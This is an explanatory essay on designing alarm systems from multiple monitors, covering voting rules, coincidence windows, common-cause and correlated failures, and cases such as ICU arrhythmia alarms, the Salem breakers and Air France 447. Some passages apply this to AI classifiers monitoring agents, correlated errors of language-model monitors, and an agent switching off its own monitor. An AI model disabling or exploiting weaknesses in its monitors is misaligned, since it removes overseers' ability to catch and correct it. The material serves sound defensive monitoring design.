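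Suppose each monitor produces a score. Without the event, scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the event, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation stays the same. The designer allows the whole system a false-alarm probability of 1%.

To keep false alarms to 1%, a single monitor needs a set point of 2.33 and catches 37% of events. If either of two monitors can sound the alarm (1oo2), each may vote falsely only about 0.5% of the time. If both must agree (2oo2), each may vote falsely 10% of the time, because 10% of 10% is 1%.

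| Trigger | Set point | Events caught |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.33 | 37% |
| 1oo2 | 2.57 for each | 49% |
| 2oo2 | 1.28 for each | 58% |
| Sum of the two scores | 3.29 for the sum | 69% |

In this example, 2oo2 catches more events than 1oo2 when both rules have the same false-alarm allowance. If both monitors had kept the single monitor's set point of 2.33, 1oo2 would have caught 61% of events and 2oo2 only 14%. The 2oo2 figure is so low because agreement was added without lowering the set points.

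2oo2 is not always better. If the system could tolerate false alarms 20% of the time, 1oo2 would catch 95% of events and 2oo2 would catch 94%. The example also assumes that the event raises both scores equally, but a fire may reach only one of two detectors.

Adding the scores works best because a vote ignores how far each score is from the set point. Suppose the monitors score 2.2 and 1.2. Neither score reaches the 1oo2 set point, and the second falls just short of the 2oo2 set point, so neither rule raises an alarm. The sum, 3.4, is enough to raise one. With these bell curves, no other way of combining the two scores catches more events at the same false-alarm rate. The gain is nearly as large as from adding a third monitor, since three monitors voting 2oo3 with adjusted set points would catch 74% of events.

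An AI developer whose classifiers each score an agent's activity could therefore do better by passing on the scores than by reducing each one to "suspicious" or "clear". But one faulty monitor reporting a huge score can then sound the alarm alone. Capping each score's contribution would prevent that.

### Give better monitors more weight

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best way to combine yes-or-no votes from monitors when some are much better than others. The method computes the likelihood ratio L from all the votes together and, as in the earlier decision rule, compares it with the threshold C_FA(1 − p)/(C_M p).

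When monitors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A monitor i with miss probability mᵢ and false-vote probability fᵢ contributes

(1 − mᵢ)/fᵢ if it votes, and mᵢ/(1 − fᵢ) if it stays silent.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each monitor adds a positive weight when it votes and a negative one when it does not. A monitor that rarely misses subtracts more when it is silent. The alarm sounds when the total passes the logarithm of the cost threshold.

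If the monitors are all equally good, only the number of votes matters, and the weighted vote becomes a KooN rule. For the monitors in the binomial table, a vote multiplies the odds of an event by 90, as before, and a silence multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101. Three of them give these likelihood ratios:

| Votes out of three | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
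| 2 | 818 |
| 3 | 729,000 |

With p = 0.001, the threshold is 999 × C_FA/C_M. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.999. One vote falls just short of that and two votes easily exceed it, so the best rule is 2oo3. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1, so one vote is enough and the best rule is 1oo3.

The best rule changes from 2oo3 to 1oo3 when a miss does about 1,090 times as much harm as a false alarm. The first case is close to that boundary, so the choice hardly matters. Over 100,000 days, misses and false alarms together do as much harm as about 2,800 false alarms under 2oo3 and 3,100 under 1oo3. In the second case the choice matters a great deal, because the total harm equals that of 28,000 false alarms under 2oo3 and 4,000 under 1oo3. Below the boundary, 2oo3 remains the best rule until a miss is barely worse than a false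 alarm. A designer who knows that a miss is between about 2 and 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm can therefore choose 2oo3 without a more exact figure.

When monitors differ in quality, a plain vote can do worse than the best monitor alone. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of events and votes falsely on 0.1% of days, while two others each miss 30% and vote falsely on 5%. Under 2oo3, the three together miss 13% of events and raise false alarms on 0.26% of days, both worse than the good monitor alone. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and p is still 0.001, the weighted vote ignores the two weaker monitors and sounds the alarm whenever the good one votes.

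The method depends on knowing each monitor's error rates, and a monitor whose error rates are underestimated gets too much weight. When the monitors are about equally reliable, a plain KooN rule performs almost as well and is easier to check.

### How close together the votes must fall

A concurrent trigger also needs a coincidence window, whose length affects the false-alarm rate as directly as K does. Suppose two monitors cast false votes at random times, at average rates r₁ and r₂, and the trigger accepts two votes that fall within a time τ of each other in either order. Each vote from the first monitor then has a period of length 2τ around it, from τ before to τ after, in which a vote from the second produces an alarm. The second monitor casts 2τr₂ votes in that period on average, so accidental alarms happen at the rate

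2τr₁r₂

This holds as long as the time between false votes is much longer than the window. If each monitor casts one false vote a day, a pair of monitors with a one-hour window produces 2 × (1/24) = 1/12 accidental alarms a day, or one every 12 days. A five-minute window reduces that to one every 144 days. A 2oo3 trigger contains three pairs, so its accidental alarms are three times as frequent, coming every 4 days with the one-hour window and every 48 days with the five-minute window.

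The spurious trip rate for 2oo2, 2s²D, has the same form. A stuck device keeps voting until someone repairs it, so the repair time acts as the window. Similarly, if a panel holds each vote until a person resets it, the window lasts until the reset, whatever window is configured. The binomial table also used a window, since it counted any two votes on the same day as agreement.

A short window misses real events that reach the monitors at different times. An AI monitor that reads logs once an hour may vote nearly an hour after one that watches the agent live, and two computers whose clocks differ can record simultaneous votes as minutes apart.

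In a hypothetical case, the gap between the two monitors' votes during a real event averages 10 minutes and follows an exponential distribution, so short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. A one-hour window accepts 99.8% of the events that both monitors detect, while a five-minute window accepts 39%. Shortening the window from an hour to five minutes would therefore remove 11 of every 12 accidental alarms but also lose about 60% of the real ones.

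The designer should therefore base the window on the longest gap the alarm must allow for, as measured in drills or past events. If that leaves too many accidental alarms, higher set points or another monitor can reduce them. A long window doesn't delay the alarm when both monitors respond quickly, because the alarm sounds at the second vote.

### A test on hospital alarms

Few organisations publish enough alarm records to test these ideas. PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals, did so for a competition in 2015. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the competition's 1,250 alarms, which came from intensive care units in four hospitals, on monitors from three manufacturers. The alarms warned of five life-threatening heart rhythm problems, such as the heart stopping or beating far too fast.

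Each record contained signals from the five minutes before an alarm. Two channels came from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, and up to two more carried other signals, such as blood pressure or the pulse wave. Half the records also included the 30 seconds after the alarm. Competitors wrote programs to judge whether each alarm was real. They trained the programs on 750 records, and the organisers tested them on 500 hidden records, 157 with real alarms and 343 with false ones.

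A program could only cancel an alarm that the bedside monitor had already raised, so the data cannot show how many events the monitors missed. Together, the monitor and the program formed a 2oo2 trigger with the votes taken in turn, much like OpenAI's classifiers and reviewing model. Experts labelled the alarms, and the organisers excluded any on which fewer than two-thirds of the experts agreed. That probably made the test easier than real work on a ward.

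The score was

100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of real alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms cancelled, FP the number of false alarms kept and FN the number of real alarms cancelled. The factor of 5 increases the penalty for cancelling a real alarm. On the hidden records, a program would have scored 31 by cancelling no alarms and 30 by cancelling all of them.

Plešinger and colleagues won the event that allowed only the signals before the alarm, with a score of 81.39. Their program cancelled 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the real ones (about 12 of 157). Fallet and colleagues won the event that allowed another 30 seconds of signals, with a score of 85.04. Their program cancelled 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the real ones.

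The extra time helped that program considerably. Without it, the same team's entry had cancelled 77% of false alarms and 6% of real ones. Clifford's editorial on the competition, *False alarm reduction in critical care*, suggests that results like this might justify reconsidering how long an alarm may wait. The competition followed a standard that allows 10 seconds from the start of the event, according to *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015). Thirty more seconds is a long time for a patient whose heart has stopped, so a hospital might allow the delay for some rhythms but not others.

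The organisers also combined the programs by majority vote. A vote of all 38 final entries scored 60.15 without the extra signals, far below the winner, because so many entries were poor. A vote of the 13 entries that had scored best on the training records reached 84.26, better than any single program, and 87.04 with the extra 30 seconds. Clifford and colleagues admit that they picked the number 13 after seeing the test results, which inflates those two scores. A vote of eleven entries also beat the best single program, so the finding does not depend on using exactly 13.

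This matches the example of one good monitor outvoted by two weak ones. Clifford's editorial draws the same lesson and recommends weighting each voter by its accuracy and by the quality of the signal. However, the independence assumption predicted the result poorly. If thirteen programs each kept 90% of real alarms and erred independently, a majority vote would lose about one real alarm in 10,000. The actual vote lost 6%, presumably because the programs read the same signals.

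Scores have risen only modestly since then. In a follow-up round in 2016, the winning team raised its score from 81.39 to 81.62. The highest published score on the competition's measure is 83.08, according to Ramachandran's *SigmaMedStat* (2026). It came from a later program that used hand-designed features of the signals.

*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) uses a newer set of 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals. All were for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and was the hardest of the five to judge in 2015. The paper's neural network was trained to classify each alarm from the preceding 10 seconds and, as a side task, to reproduce the patient's blood pressure with a simple physical model of the circulation. A loose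 electrode can make the ECG look like tachycardia but doesn't affect blood pressure, so the side task makes the network less likely to rely on such patterns.

The network scored 85.08, against 80.08 for the best earlier method under the same conditions, and kept 95.8% of real alarms. Removing the blood-pressure signal lowered the score by 1.3 points, while replacing it with random noise, which the network processed as a genuine signal, lowered it by 5. These two figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a monitor producing noise can do more harm than a missing one.

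Ramachandran's own program left the set point at its default, so it cancelled an alarm whenever it estimated the chance of a real event at below 50%. It used 498 of the public records from 2015 and cancelled 65 of the 158 real alarms. The study also lists 263 alarms for ventricular flutter, although the public records contain only 58 for flutter and fibrillation combined, so some of its results by rhythm are probably mislabelled.

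Dividing the false alarms removed by the real alarms lost makes these filters easier to compare:

| Filter | Real alarms lost | False alarms removed | False alarms removed for each real one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran | 41% | 85% | 4 |
| Plešinger and colleagues | 8% | 88% | about 24 |
| Majority of 13 entries | 6% | 90% | about 33 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 4% | about 86% | about 50 |
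| Fallet and colleagues, with 30 more seconds | 1% | 80% | over 100 |

The last row is the least certain because only 250 test records had the extra 30 seconds. A loss of 1% there is probably a single alarm. The rows also come from different sets of records, so small differences between them mean little.

A filter does more good than harm only if losing one real alarm is less bad than keeping the number of false alarms in the last column. A filter that fails this test can still score higher in the competition than no filter. If losing a real alarm is five times as bad as keeping a false one, Ramachandran's filter does slightly more harm than leaving every alarm on, yet the competition's formula would give it 50 points, compared with 32 for leaving every alarm on.

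A hospital that considers one lost cardiac alarm worse than 50 false ones would reject the first three filters in the table and have no clear reason to adopt the fourth. It might still accept the filter that waits 30 seconds, if the delay does less harm than the false alarms it prevents.

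## Check whether the monitors fail together

The voting formulas so far assume that monitors fail independently. When they don't, extra monitors prevent far fewer misses than the formulas predict, as happened with the majority vote of thirteen hospital programs. Monitors fail together when one cause breaks several of them at once, or when all of them work properly but the event is hard for any of them to detect.

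### When one cause breaks several monitors

When several monitors fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the example of two pressure sensors. Each sensor can break by itself, but both will miss high pressure if solids plug the pipe connection they share, or if someone has miscalibrated them both.

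Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a *coupling factor*, the feature the monitors share that lets the root cause affect them all. If a technician calibrates two sensors from the same incorrect sheet, the error on the sheet is the root cause and the shared sheet is the coupling factor. Checking calibration sheets more carefully would help a single sensor as much as a pair. Having a different technician calibrate each sensor from a separate sheet would not reduce the number of mistakes, but most would then affect only one sensor.

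The most common way to add shared causes to the voting formulas is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. β is the fraction of a monitor's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every monitor. With λ as the rate of latent faults and T as the time between tests, a 1oo2 alarm has this average probability of failure on demand:

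[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

The first term applies the earlier formula for two independent devices only to the failures that each device has by itself. The second applies the single-device formula to the shared failures, because two devices that always fail together protect no better than one. The 2oo3 formula has the same second term, and its first term is [(1 − β)λT]².

The table shows the effect on devices that each fail on 1% of demands, so λT is 0.02.

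| Rule | No shared causes | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | 0.013% | 0.023% | 0.11% |
| 1oo3 | 0.0002% | 0.010% | 0.10% |
| 2oo3 | 0.040% | 0.049% | 0.13% |

If any one device can trigger the alarm and failures have no shared causes, adding a third device to two cuts the miss rate by a factor of 67. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the third device cuts the miss rate by only about a tenth, and adding more identical devices can't bring it below 0.1%.

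For a 1oo2 alarm, the shared term is larger than the independent term once β exceeds about two-thirds of λT (1.3% here). This threshold is lower for more reliable devices. Frequent testing also helps less than it seemed to, because halving T divides the independent term by four but only halves the shared one.

The result therefore depends mostly on β. Few plants have enough failures to measure it, so engineers usually estimate it from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training, and gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades eight factors and gives a β of 30% if all are at their worst and 0.1% if all are at their best. It gives the most weight to operating procedures, ahead of the physical separation of the devices.

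Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous, that nobody explains its scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses doesn't change β. A designer should try both ends of the plausible range for β. In the table, raising β from 1% to 10% makes the 1oo2 alarm miss almost five times as many demands.

The model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the monitors. A power surge might destroy only two detectors out of three, which defeats 2oo3 but not 1oo3. A Norwegian method corrects for this by multiplying the shared-cause term by 0.5 for 1oo3 and by 2 for 2oo3, values based on expert judgement. With β at 10%, the 2oo3 alarm in the table would then miss 0.24% of demands, about twice as many as a 1oo2 pair. The simple model gives the two rules almost the same miss rate, so it underestimates how often 2oo3 fails.

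### Shared causes and false alarms

A 2oo2 alarm, by contrast, is less likely to miss an incident as β rises, because its miss probability is (1 − β/2)λT. The safety consultancy exida explains why its software gives this result. One failed device is enough to stop the pair from raising an alarm, so two devices that fail together cause fewer misses than two that fail at different times.

Shared faults cause more false alarms, which a 2oo2 rule is supposed to prevent. Suppose each device gets stuck voting for an alarm once in ten years and a repair takes 72 hours. If the faults are independent, the pair causes a false alarm about once in 6,000 years. If a tenth of the faults affect both devices, it causes one about every 100 years. That is still ten times better than a single device, but far short of the roughly 600-fold improvement calculated for independent faults.

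### The Salem breakers

In February 1983, a shared cause defeated a 1oo2 shutdown at Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey. Two circuit breakers in series carried the current that held the reactor's control rods up. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and stop the chain reaction. On 25 February, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. Operators shut the reactor down by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that both breakers had also failed to open on an automatic signal three days earlier, when an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at about the same moment.

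The same part had stuck in both breakers after poor maintenance. This part should trip the breaker when its voltage disappears. The manual switch worked because it also operated a second kind of trip device in each breaker. The US nuclear regulator later required similar plants to connect the automatic signal to that second device as well.

Salem's sensors and voting logic worked correctly. The shared cause of failure was in the breakers that carried out the decision, so a designer who checked only the sensors for shared causes would have missed it. The remedy was cheaper than adding a third breaker. It gave each existing breaker another way to open, which would work even if the original part was poorly maintained.

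### Events that are hard for every monitor

Two working monitors with nothing in common can still miss the same events. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. The paper studies systems in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, but its argument applies to any monitors.

Let m(x) be the probability that a monitor of some kind misses the event x. It can be thought of as the share of all the monitors that competent teams might have built that would miss this event. Two teams now each build one without any contact. For a given event, their monitors miss independently, so both miss it with probability m(x)². Averaging over all events gives

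P(both miss) = average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

The second step uses the definition of variance. The squared average is the pair's miss rate under the independence assumption. Because variance is never negative, the pair's actual miss rate is at least that high, and the two are equal only if all events are equally hard to detect.

In the earlier example, each monitor missed 10% of events. Suppose a fifth of the events are hard, and each monitor misses a hard event with probability 0.42 and any other event with probability 0.02. Each monitor's average miss rate is still 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But both monitors miss 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 0.036 of the events, or 3.6% instead of 1%.

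| Rule | Misses if all events are equally hard | Misses if a fifth are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 1oo3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 16.4% |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 2oo4 | 0.4% | 4.1% |

The 2oo3 rule now removes less than a quarter of a single monitor's misses, instead of the nearly three-quarters it seemed to remove. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10% of events.

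The teams in this example never influenced each other, but their monitors tend to miss the same events because some events are harder to detect. If the first monitor misses an event, there is an 84% chance that the event was a hard one, and the second monitor misses 42% of hard events. Overall, the second monitor misses 36% of the events that the first one missed, compared with 10% of all events.

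The problem remains even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which programs failed on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on less than one input in a billion. When they accounted for some inputs being harder than others, achieving that rate took seventeen programs.

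Adding monitors can make a majority vote less reliable. If most of the monitors that teams might build would miss some event, a majority vote among more monitors is more likely to miss it. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose as they added more.

The same formula covers false votes, with ordinary days in place of events. Suppose each monitor votes falsely on 1% of ordinary days. Builders drill on one ordinary day in a hundred, and on those days each monitor has about an even chance of voting, which accounts for most of its false votes. Both monitors then vote falsely on about 0.26% of ordinary days, compared with 0.01% under the binomial formula, so the 2oo2 alarm raises about 26 times as many false alarms as the designer expected.

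### Monitors that find different events hard

The formula assumes that both monitors come from the same kind of design process, so the same events are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each event, which can be written m_A(x) and m_B(x), and the result becomes

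P(both miss) = (average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + covariance of m_A and m_B

Covariance is positive if events that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike variance, which can never be negative, it can reduce joint misses below the level expected if the methods missed events independently.

In the example, suppose method B also has a hard fifth, but a completely different one. Each monitor still misses 10% of events alone, but both miss only 0.36%, a tenth of the 3.6% they missed when they shared the same hard events. If the hard events overlap as much as chance would produce, both monitors miss exactly 1% of events, the same as if their misses were independent and about three times the figure with no overlap.

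A smoke detector and a heat detector are more likely to differ in this way than two brands of smoke detector. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide methods among monitors for some individual triggers, but found no simple rule for a two-out-of-three (2oo3) trigger that a designer could verify in practice.

Using different designs also has drawbacks. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reports that Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, while Boeing decided against this for the 777, though each used more than one kind of processor. Keeping the software teams apart would have limited their discussions with the system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such a mistake affects every version, however differently the teams write them.

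### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write the same program from the same specification without discussing it. The program was a kind of alarm that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

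Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Most of the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independent failures would have produced fewer than one such case. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

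Pairing some of the programs would have added almost no protection. One from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. Running the two as a 1oo2 pair would have been no better than running the Virginia program alone.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Even different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same input.

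Littlewood and colleagues note that a 2oo3 vote was still about ten times as reliable as a single program, averaged over every possible group of three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been several hundred times as reliable. Some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of 241 intermediate and final results was wrong, even if the launch decision was right, so their numbers don't directly measure missed missiles. The programs were also short, at no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience.

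### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had developed the multi-version method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programming was casual classroom work, that the problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

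In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (around 1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, since different faults can make programs fail together. The UCLA study had not reported how often its programs failed on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results in detail, so the six programs had little room to differ.

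The reply quotes the critics to refute them, so it is hardly neutral. But it also cites a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, and one of the critics was on that study's team. The study used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. Its 2oo3 votes failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs, a large gain but again not the one independence predicts.

This settles the narrower question of whether a designer can assume independence because separate teams did the work. The critics may still be right that a more disciplined process reduces the overlap, but at the time of the reply, nobody had run a controlled experiment comparing the two ways of working.

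### AI monitors

Language models also make correlated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and it was also higher between models that were individually more accurate.

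If an AI developer replaces both of its monitors with better models, each might therefore miss fewer incidents, but a larger share of those misses might be common to both. The pair would probably still improve, but by less than you'd expect from the individual scores. Choosing models from two developers should help, but it probably won't make strong models independent, given the link between accuracy and shared errors.

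The agreement figure doesn't carry over to an alarm, because two monitors that can only vote or stay silent always agree when both miss an event. The designer needs to know how often both are wrong, which the figure doesn't measure.

Monitors that run different models can also rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested twelve monitors on payments proposed by an AI agent. Each monitor combined one of four small language models with one of three records, and checked every payment against that record. A payment went through only if enough monitors approved it. Blocking a correct payment counted as a false alarm, and letting a fraudulent one through counted as a miss.

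If an invoice is wrong, four monitors that all read it are little better than one. Zanolini compared the best rule that counted votes with one that counted sources. The second rule approved a payment if the approving monitors had together read at least two different records, regardless of how many monitors approved. On new data that included attempts to mislead the monitors, it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and was equally safe against fraud.

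Zanolini also ran a stricter test, planned in advance, of whether any rule could have blocked every fraud and approved every correct payment in the study's worst attacks. No rule could with these twelve monitors, because in one case the only monitors still approving correct payments had all read the same record.

The setting was also narrow. The payments were synthetic, the twelve monitors used small models, and each record was enough by itself to show whether a payment was correct. A developer watching for an agent that exceeds its permissions may not have independent records like these. The developer can't use the 0.9% figure to estimate how its own alarm would perform, but it can easily try counting sources on past data.

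### List what the monitors share

A designer can look for shared causes of failure before collecting any data. For each monitor, the designer traces the path from the event to the person or machine that responds and lists everything the monitor depends on along the way. Anything that appears on two lists can make both monitors fail.

| What the monitors may share | How it can make them fail together |
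|---|---|
| Input | Both read one log, and the log stops recording |
| Model or design | Both use the same base model or detector type, so the same events are hard for them |
| Power | One blown fuse or exhausted battery turns both off |
| Network | Both send their votes through one switch |
| Maintainer | One person makes the same mistake on both, or one update changes both |
| Alert channel | Both vote, but the only paging service is down |

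The list should also include the surroundings, because heat, dust or ice can affect every sensor in one place. For example, all of an aircraft's airspeed probes can ice up at once. For each shared item, the designer can separate the monitors, replace one with a different kind, or accept the risk and include it in β. Separate power supplies are often cheap, but a second source of evidence may be expensive or nonexistent. Without one, the designer should count the monitors that share a source as roughly one monitor.

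### Measure how often they miss together

The designer also has to measure how much the hard events overlap, because the list can't show it. This requires a set of real or staged events and a record of which monitors voted on each. Each monitor's total isn't enough, because a good pair that catches different events can have the same totals as a useless pair that catches the same ones.

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of 200 events. If they were independent, they would both miss about two. In the example with hard events, they would both miss about seven. The count of joint misses can then replace the independence assumption in the voting rules:

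- 1oo2 misses the events that both monitors miss.
- 2oo2 misses the first monitor's misses plus the second's, minus the joint ones.
- 2oo3 misses the joint misses of all three pairs added together, minus twice the number that all three miss.

The designer can count false alarms the same way on ordinary days. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the average over all the pairs that teams might build, but a particular pair can be much better or worse, as happened with the 27 programs. The designer should therefore measure the monitors that will be installed, and measure them again when one changes.

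A small test can't prove that joint misses are rare. If two monitors never miss together in 200 events, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before we can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Most alarms will never have that many real events, and staged ones count only if they are as varied and difficult as the real ones.

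Sorting the joint misses by type of event is useful even when there are few of them. In the example, 99% of the joint misses come from the hard fifth. Adding a third monitor of the same kind under a single trigger would reduce the alarm's misses from 3.6% to 1.5%. A different kind of monitor that caught 90% of the hard events but only half of the others would reduce them to about 0.4%, provided its misses within each type were independent of the first two monitors' misses. That monitor would miss 42% of events on its own, so a designer who compared only individual scores would reject it.

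## Check whether the event can disable the monitor

An event can stop a working monitor from voting. Fire can burn through a detector's cable, and an AI agent can switch off the program that monitors it. The misses counted so far come only from monitors that were broken before the event began, or that worked throughout but failed to recognise it.

A good maintenance record is weak evidence that a monitor will keep working during the event, because nearly all of the record comes from days without the event. Suppose ordinary faults disable a monitor on one day in 1,000. The event also happens on one day in 1,000, and it disables the monitor one time in five. Over 100,000 days, ordinary faults disable the monitor on 100 days, and the 100 events disable it on 20 more. Those 20 days lower its uptime only from 99.90% to 99.88%.

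The designer needs the chance of a vote given the event:

P(vote | event) = (1 − d) × P(vote | event, monitor still working)

The probability that the event disables the monitor before it can vote is d. The monitor in the earlier examples catches 90% of events when it is working. If d is 20%, it catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of events. Blowing test smoke at a detector measures the 90% but not d.

An event can stop a vote in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others:

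| How the event stops the vote | What the control panel receives |
|---|---|
| It overloads the monitor | A reading that looks normal |
| It produces a reading that the system rejects as implausible | "Invalid", or nothing |
| It cuts the monitor's power or network | Nothing |
| It blocks the alert channel | A vote that never reaches the people who should respond |
| The thing being monitored interferes, on purpose or by accident | Anything from silence to a false report that all is well |

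### A counter that reads low when radiation is high

Many radiation detectors count pulses, one for each particle or gamma ray they register. After each pulse the detector needs a short time to recover, called its *dead time* and written τ. In one common type, the detector does not count radiation that arrives during the recovery, and each new arrival starts the recovery again. It therefore counts an arrival only if nothing else arrived in the preceding τ seconds. For random arrivals at an average rate n, the probability of such a gap is exp(−nτ), so the observed rate is

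n × exp(−nτ)

Suppose the dead time is 100 microseconds and the set point is 100 counts a second.

| True arrivals per second | Counts per second | Does the detector vote? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | No |
| 1,000 | 905 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 337 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 5 | No |

The alarm sounds at about 100 to 65,000 arrivals a second and is silent above that. At 100,000 arrivals a second, the detector's reading is a tenth of what it would be at 50, so anyone looking at the display would think the rate was low.

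Lowering the set point hardly helps. At 10 counts a second instead of 100, the alarm would still go silent at about 91,000 arrivals a second. Cutting the dead time to 10 microseconds, with the set point left at 100, would raise the limit to about 910,000.

Large accidents close to the detector are most likely to overload it. If the alarm is set to just detect the smallest accident it must catch from 20 metres away, an accident 100 times as large would overload and silence the detector from anywhere within about 8 metres.

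The rate has to climb through the working range first, so a slow accident would trigger the alarm then. The panel should hold that vote, because the detector may stop voting seconds later. A fast accident might not produce a vote at all. If the rate doubled every millisecond, the detector would register only about 14 counts on the way to 65,000, too few for a detector that averages over a full second and needs 100.

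In another type of counter, radiation that arrives during the dead time doesn't extend it, so the reading levels off near 1/τ, or 10,000 counts a second in this example, and never falls back below the set point. The designer could also keep the first detector and add a second behind shielding that lets through a hundredth of the radiation. The second would vote when between about 10,000 and 6.5 million arrivals a second reached the first. A single trigger would then cover everything from 100 to 6.5 million arrivals a second, but a concurrent trigger would work only between 10,000 and 65,000, where both detectors vote, and would miss the smallest and largest accidents.

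*Criticality Accident Alarm System* has separate design clauses on the system's vulnerability, earthquake tolerance and failure warnings. Its section on testing covers radiation response, initial tests and periodic tests. A weak test source can't reveal overload because this type of counter reads correctly at low rates. A test for overload has to expose a sample detector to the highest dose rate it could receive in an accident and check that the alarm sounds and keeps sounding.

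### Air France 447 and the reading that seemed impossible

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard. French investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and within a minute the pilots' control inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

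The A330's stall warning depends on that angle, the *angle of attack*. Three units each supply a value, and the warning sounds when the highest valid value passes a threshold. This is a 1oo3 trigger, so it should still work if any two units fail. But the system treated all three angles as invalid if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a true reading.

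In the stall, the measured speeds fell that low while the aircraft was still high above the sea. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. Whenever an angle of attack reading became valid again, it was at least 35 degrees and the warning restarted.

The warning therefore responded backwards to the controls. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the measured speed rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning sounded. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

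Ice could also raise the set point. On the A330, the warning sounds at a larger angle of attack at low speed than at high speed, and the aircraft bases the set point on the highest valid speed reading. If ice makes every reading too low, the aircraft has to reach a larger angle before the warning sounds.

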